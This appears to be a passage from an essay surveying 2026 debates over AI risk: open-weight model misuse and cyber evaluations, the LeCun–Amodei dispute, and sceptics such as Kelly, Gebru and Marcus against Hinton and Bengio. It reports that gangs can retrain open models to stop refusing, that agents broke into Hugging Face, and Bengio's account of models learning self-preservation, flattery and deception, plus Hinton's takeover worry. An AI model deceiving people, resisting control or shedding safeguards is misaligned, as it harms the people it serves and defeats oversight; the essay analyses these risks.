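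If the weights are public, the gang can download them and run the model on machines it owns or rents. If the model refuses, the gang can retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer will not know. After news of the attack comes out, the developer can publish a safer version, but the gang keeps the old one and can pass its modified copy to others. The hospital also benefits from public weights, because its security staff can run the same model without sending patient records to an outside company and use it to look for weaknesses in the network. The outcome depends on whether they find and repair those weaknesses before the gang exploits them.

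Both sides largely accept this description. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

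Amodei replied three days later in a statement for Anthropic. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. LeCun's answer to misuse, he told TIME, is "my good AI against your bad AI". That is plausible for the hospital, which can repair a server in a day once it knows what is wrong, but much less plausible for a pandemic.

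### The evidence of 2026

The most authoritative survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, which over 100 experts guided and makes no policy recommendations. It confirms that open models help research and innovation, but also that their safeguards are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models once they are released. The "marginal risk", meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do without it, is what matters for policy.

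Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This does not prove that the models would have helped, but it roughly matches what Amodei had forecast and when. LeCun had told TIME in January 2024 that a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had found no such help from the systems of the day. He added that future systems were "a different story", and the models released in 2025 are such systems.

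Hacking ability has been measured better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, although neither faced the active defenders that a well-protected network would have. At advertised prices, a long run of this kind cost about $85 with Claude, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

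AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Attackers who rely on open models do trail behind, as LeCun hopes, but they trail because the most capable models are closed. If the leading companies followed his advice and opened their models, defenders would lose those months of preparation.

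The safeguards on open models are also weak before anyone tampers with them. The Next Web reports that the safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and risky biology tasks, and it refused none of them. In the same report, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model. They found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that it helped with attacks without refusing.

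LeCun's side also has a real example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Hugging Face's chief executive overstates the significance of this, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. I would not generalise to hospitals either, because Hugging Face is a technology company with many people who know how to run these models.

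None of these tests measured actual harm, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The tests also cover only misuse, which is one of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. On loss of control, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) finds "no substantial evidence" that open release increases the risk. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that finding, so its admission there that misuse risks are irreversible is more credible than the finding. Nobody could recall an open model that turned out to resist human control either.

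The tests are irrelevant to LeCun's worry about culture and democracy, because a few companies could gain too much influence over what people read even if every fear about hackers and viruses were justified.

### Does Anthropic want open models banned?

In June LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. On 22 November he directed the charge at Amodei, in reply to a post on X that showed a video of the 2023 testimony. He wrote that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" had always been about "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", leaving Amodei in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

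In February 2019, OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version as too dangerous. Researchers at Cornell University later rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public, according to Guancha's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). LeCun is right that the alarm was overdone, but this does not show that Amodei wanted control, because people can give a mistaken warning in good faith.

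In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei denies the charge: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips from China and to stop industrial-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In his 2023 testimony, he likewise recommended testing and did not propose a ban.

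So the charge is wrong as LeCun words it, but mandatory tests could still keep some open models off the market. If a closed model and an open one were equally capable of helping with a biological weapon, the closed one might pass because its maker monitors every user, while the open one might fail because nobody can monitor all its users. For the most capable models, the rule would amount to a ban on open release. Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research that might make them safer. LeCun could reasonably answer that a company selling closed models would benefit from such a rule. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) makes a similar point about closed laboratories in general.

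LeCun criticised the American government's order against foreign users, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie. He also objected to Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos only to selected companies, though he granted that the risks of AI "must be mitigated", according to Maddyness. The order was possible because Anthropic hosts its models and can cut users off. Amodei wants companies to have that power in case a model proves dangerous, but LeCun trusts neither companies nor governments with it.

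## Other sceptics in Wired, and the warnings beside them

LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people eventually, and he trusts engineers to keep them under control. Other people who reject AI doom disagree with him on one or both points. Kevin Kelly, Wired's founding editor, doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wrote in Wired that a movement devoted to AI safety was making AI more harmful. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of LLMs, expects AI to cause deaths but not human extinction.

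### Is there such a thing as superhuman intelligence?

Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, objects to the idea that intelligence is a single scale, with animals at the lower end, humans above them and AI about to overtake us. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent than humans in other ways. Kelly expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things but none better at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. The essay first appeared in the online magazine Backchannel, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*.

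Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments, and cells take weeks or years to respond. For the same reason, he doubts that a machine slightly smarter than us could quickly think up a smarter one, which would think up another, and so on.

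In a direct reply, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* calls it "almost certain" that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. Kelly's example of squirrels, which remember acorns better than we do, gives little reason to doubt this, because their better memory doesn't stop us from cutting down the oaks. A machine that was far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning could be dangerous even if it could not fold a shirt.

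Kelly's prediction that no AI would be general-purpose has also held up poorly. The Claude model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis belongs to a family that people also use for office work and programming. His point about experiments has held up better, and gives good reason to doubt that a new AI could transform medicine overnight. But it applies much less to mathematics and software, where a test may take seconds, and AI research is largely software.

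Kelly admitted that he could be wrong and that the chance of a runaway superintelligence was "greater than zero". He compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some precautions but shouldn't govern city planning.

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, also argued against the idea that AI will supersede humans, in a Wired opinion piece that MIT News summarises. He wanted people to think about systems that combine humans and machines, which he called "extended intelligence".

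### Gebru and the present-harm critics

Gebru's opinion piece, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, came out in late 2022, some months before the extinction statement. She wrote that effective altruism had gained alarming influence over AI research and was "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". This is a more serious charge than wasting people's time, because it would mean that people who fear dangerous AI are helping to bring it about.

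Two of the most prominent people who warn of extinction now partly agree with her. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing on because China might get there first. Bengio went further in an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Both men still think the danger is real, and it is consistent to believe that safety-minded companies have sped up a race that may end in disaster.

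Gebru later wrote a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres on the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. They group several of these ideas, including transhumanism, under the acronym TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she was most interested in the movement's connection with eugenics. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Even if the history is right, beliefs with disreputable origins can still be true, and the history is better evidence about why companies want to build such systems than about what the systems would do.

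Other present-harm critics make a simpler argument. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in which the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Their case is strongest where harm is already happening. If a biased program rejects someone's loan application, there is a victim, a company to hold responsible and often a law that applies. A regulator trying to prevent extinction has none of these. The reply is that a government can deal with biased lending and also prepare for worse, as governments do with road accidents and pandemics. But ministers and officials have limited time, so whether one concern crowds out the other is an empirical question.

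### How Wired weighed hype against risk

In the week of the extinction statement, Wired's Gadget Lab podcast released *AI Won't Wipe Out Humanity (Yet)*. According to the episode's show notes, the fear of machines taking over was an old staple of science fiction that had come to feel closer to reality. The hosts asked Will Knight, a senior writer at the magazine, how dangerous AI really was and which guardrails might prevent "the robot apocalypse". The notes also refer listeners to Knight's news story about experts who thought the threat was real.

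The title is partly a joke, and its last word leaves the opposite answer open. The title and the magazine's choice of sceptics are weak evidence of an editorial line. Knight's story reported other people's fears, Levy's interviews let LeCun make his case, and the opinion pieces by Gebru and Ito expressed only their writers' views.

Knight gave his own view that October in Carnegie Council's *Tales from the Hype Beat* (2023). He had covered AI for more than ten years and had seen people make the same mistake several times. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people imagined a giant brain that would take over everything and missed how little else the computer could do. He had a "hunch" that human-level intelligence needed much more than predicting the next word. But he also said that over the previous year, adding data and computing power had given this method abilities that people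 in the field had not expected.

Knight thought the debate about AI ethics had "completely been flipped upside down". People talking about superintelligence had pushed aside those who had spent years working on bias and misinformation, and the British government was about to hold a summit largely on long-term risks. He worried that this would let companies escape responsibility for things they could already answer for, such as a chatbot that gradually shifts its users' opinions towards whatever its owner wants.

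He called the larger fear "a worry for sure", saying nobody could disprove that a chatbot would one day get hold of nuclear codes. But he wanted detail. Researchers had published papers on models that try to deceive people, and he asked whether this was really a problem and whether it was easy to fix. Three years later, these look like the right questions. His hunch about the technology has proved less accurate, though he presented it only as a hunch.

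### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes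 were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction claim were right. They also rose by 0.12 points in the third, but that increase was too small to rule out chance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

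One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment was larger, and each participant rated every statement, whereas earlier participants had rated only one of each kind. The difference in that experiment was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce. In every group, its participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

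In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, than extinction warnings usually arouse. Talk of extinction does not seem to get more of the public's attention than these harms do.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's result that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Hoes says only, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

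More importantly, a participant can give both kinds of harm a 9 on a rating scale, but a minister with one free afternoon, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose. The present-harm critics are mostly worried about such choices, and testing their claim would require examining parliamentary agendas and research grants before and after the extinction statement. The anecdotes conflict. Knight pointed to the British summit, but the House of Lords later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

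### Marcus: dangerous, but not the end

Marcus thinks poorly of AI but is still afraid of it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two months later he refused to sign the extinction statement, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports, and asked signatories who were building such systems, "why are you working on this at all?"

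Marcus argues that a stupid AI can still be harmful. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he points out that a model with no grasp of facts is still useful for propaganda, and that an army might let a model that makes things up choose targets. In October 2026 he warned that AI would cost lives and that letting companies police themselves was not enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. LeCun shares his low opinion of LLMs but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation.

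In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks but rejected the prediction. He does not think machines are trying to take over, or will be soon, though he accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. Even a superintelligence that wanted to harm us would need a way to kill every human being, and Marcus has never seen anyone explain well how it would do so. He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

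This is a fair challenge, because people live on every continent and many remote islands, and killing nearly all of them would not be extinction. The usual reply is that someone playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how. That is a reasonable argument for expecting people to lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they would go extinct. Marcus's challenge therefore works against a confident prediction that everyone will be dead by 2030. It is much less comforting about the longer term, since people could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

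Marcus also blames a decade of doom talk for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money when they hear that the technology is powerful enough to kill everyone. Anthropic's stock market flotation gives this some support. Kennedy notes that investors bought the shares despite years of warnings from Amodei, and one investor she quotes compared the mood to "the last plane out of Saigon". This does not show that the warnings attracted buyers, since Anthropic also had a product that people pay for.

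*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball's article in Prospect, calls the doom story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". Marcus disagrees, at least about motives. He thinks many people at these companies sincerely believe the story, and cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus finds it terrifying that people who believe this carry on with the work.

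### What Hinton and Bengio fear

Hinton's argument starts with goals that people give to machines. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an Atlantic interview in which he imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own sake.

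Hinton's main fear is that a superintelligence will understand us but that our welfare will not be its main concern. LeCun says people will be safe because they set the goals. Hinton agrees that people set the goals, but he thinks a superintelligence would work out its own subgoals to reach them, and would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Bengio offers a possible explanation for such behaviour in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 blog post. Developers first train a model to imitate a vast amount of human writing. The people who wrote it had goals, and self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are among its most common themes. Developers then train the model by trial and error, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Some rewards are for finishing tasks, and staying in operation helps with almost any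 task. Others are for pleasing human raters, which a model can also do by flattering or deceiving them.

The first half of this directly answers LeCun's point that machines have no evolutionary history to give them a drive for dominance. An LLM doesn't need such a history if it learns from the writings of a species that has one. LeCun could reply that he wants to replace LLMs anyway, but the second half would apply to any system that learns to pursue goals by trial and error. The account's weakness is that human writing is also full of kindness and self-sacrifice, so we can't tell from imitation alone which patterns will prevail. Bengio calls his explanations hypotheses, and he believes a different training method could avoid the problem.

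Both men became more urgent during 2026. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio described the summer's incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control. A week later he asked for guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In his October letter he admitted that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

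Hinton told reporters in September that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as American regulators check medicines, and he compares good regulation to a steering wheel, not a brake. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

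When Kennedy asked him in November whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that", without giving a number. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median answer was 5% for an outcome such as human extinction. Such figures are guesses that nobody knows how to check. But if the true figure were close to 5%, Kelly's comparison with asteroids would fail, because no city would ignore a 5% chance of being hit.
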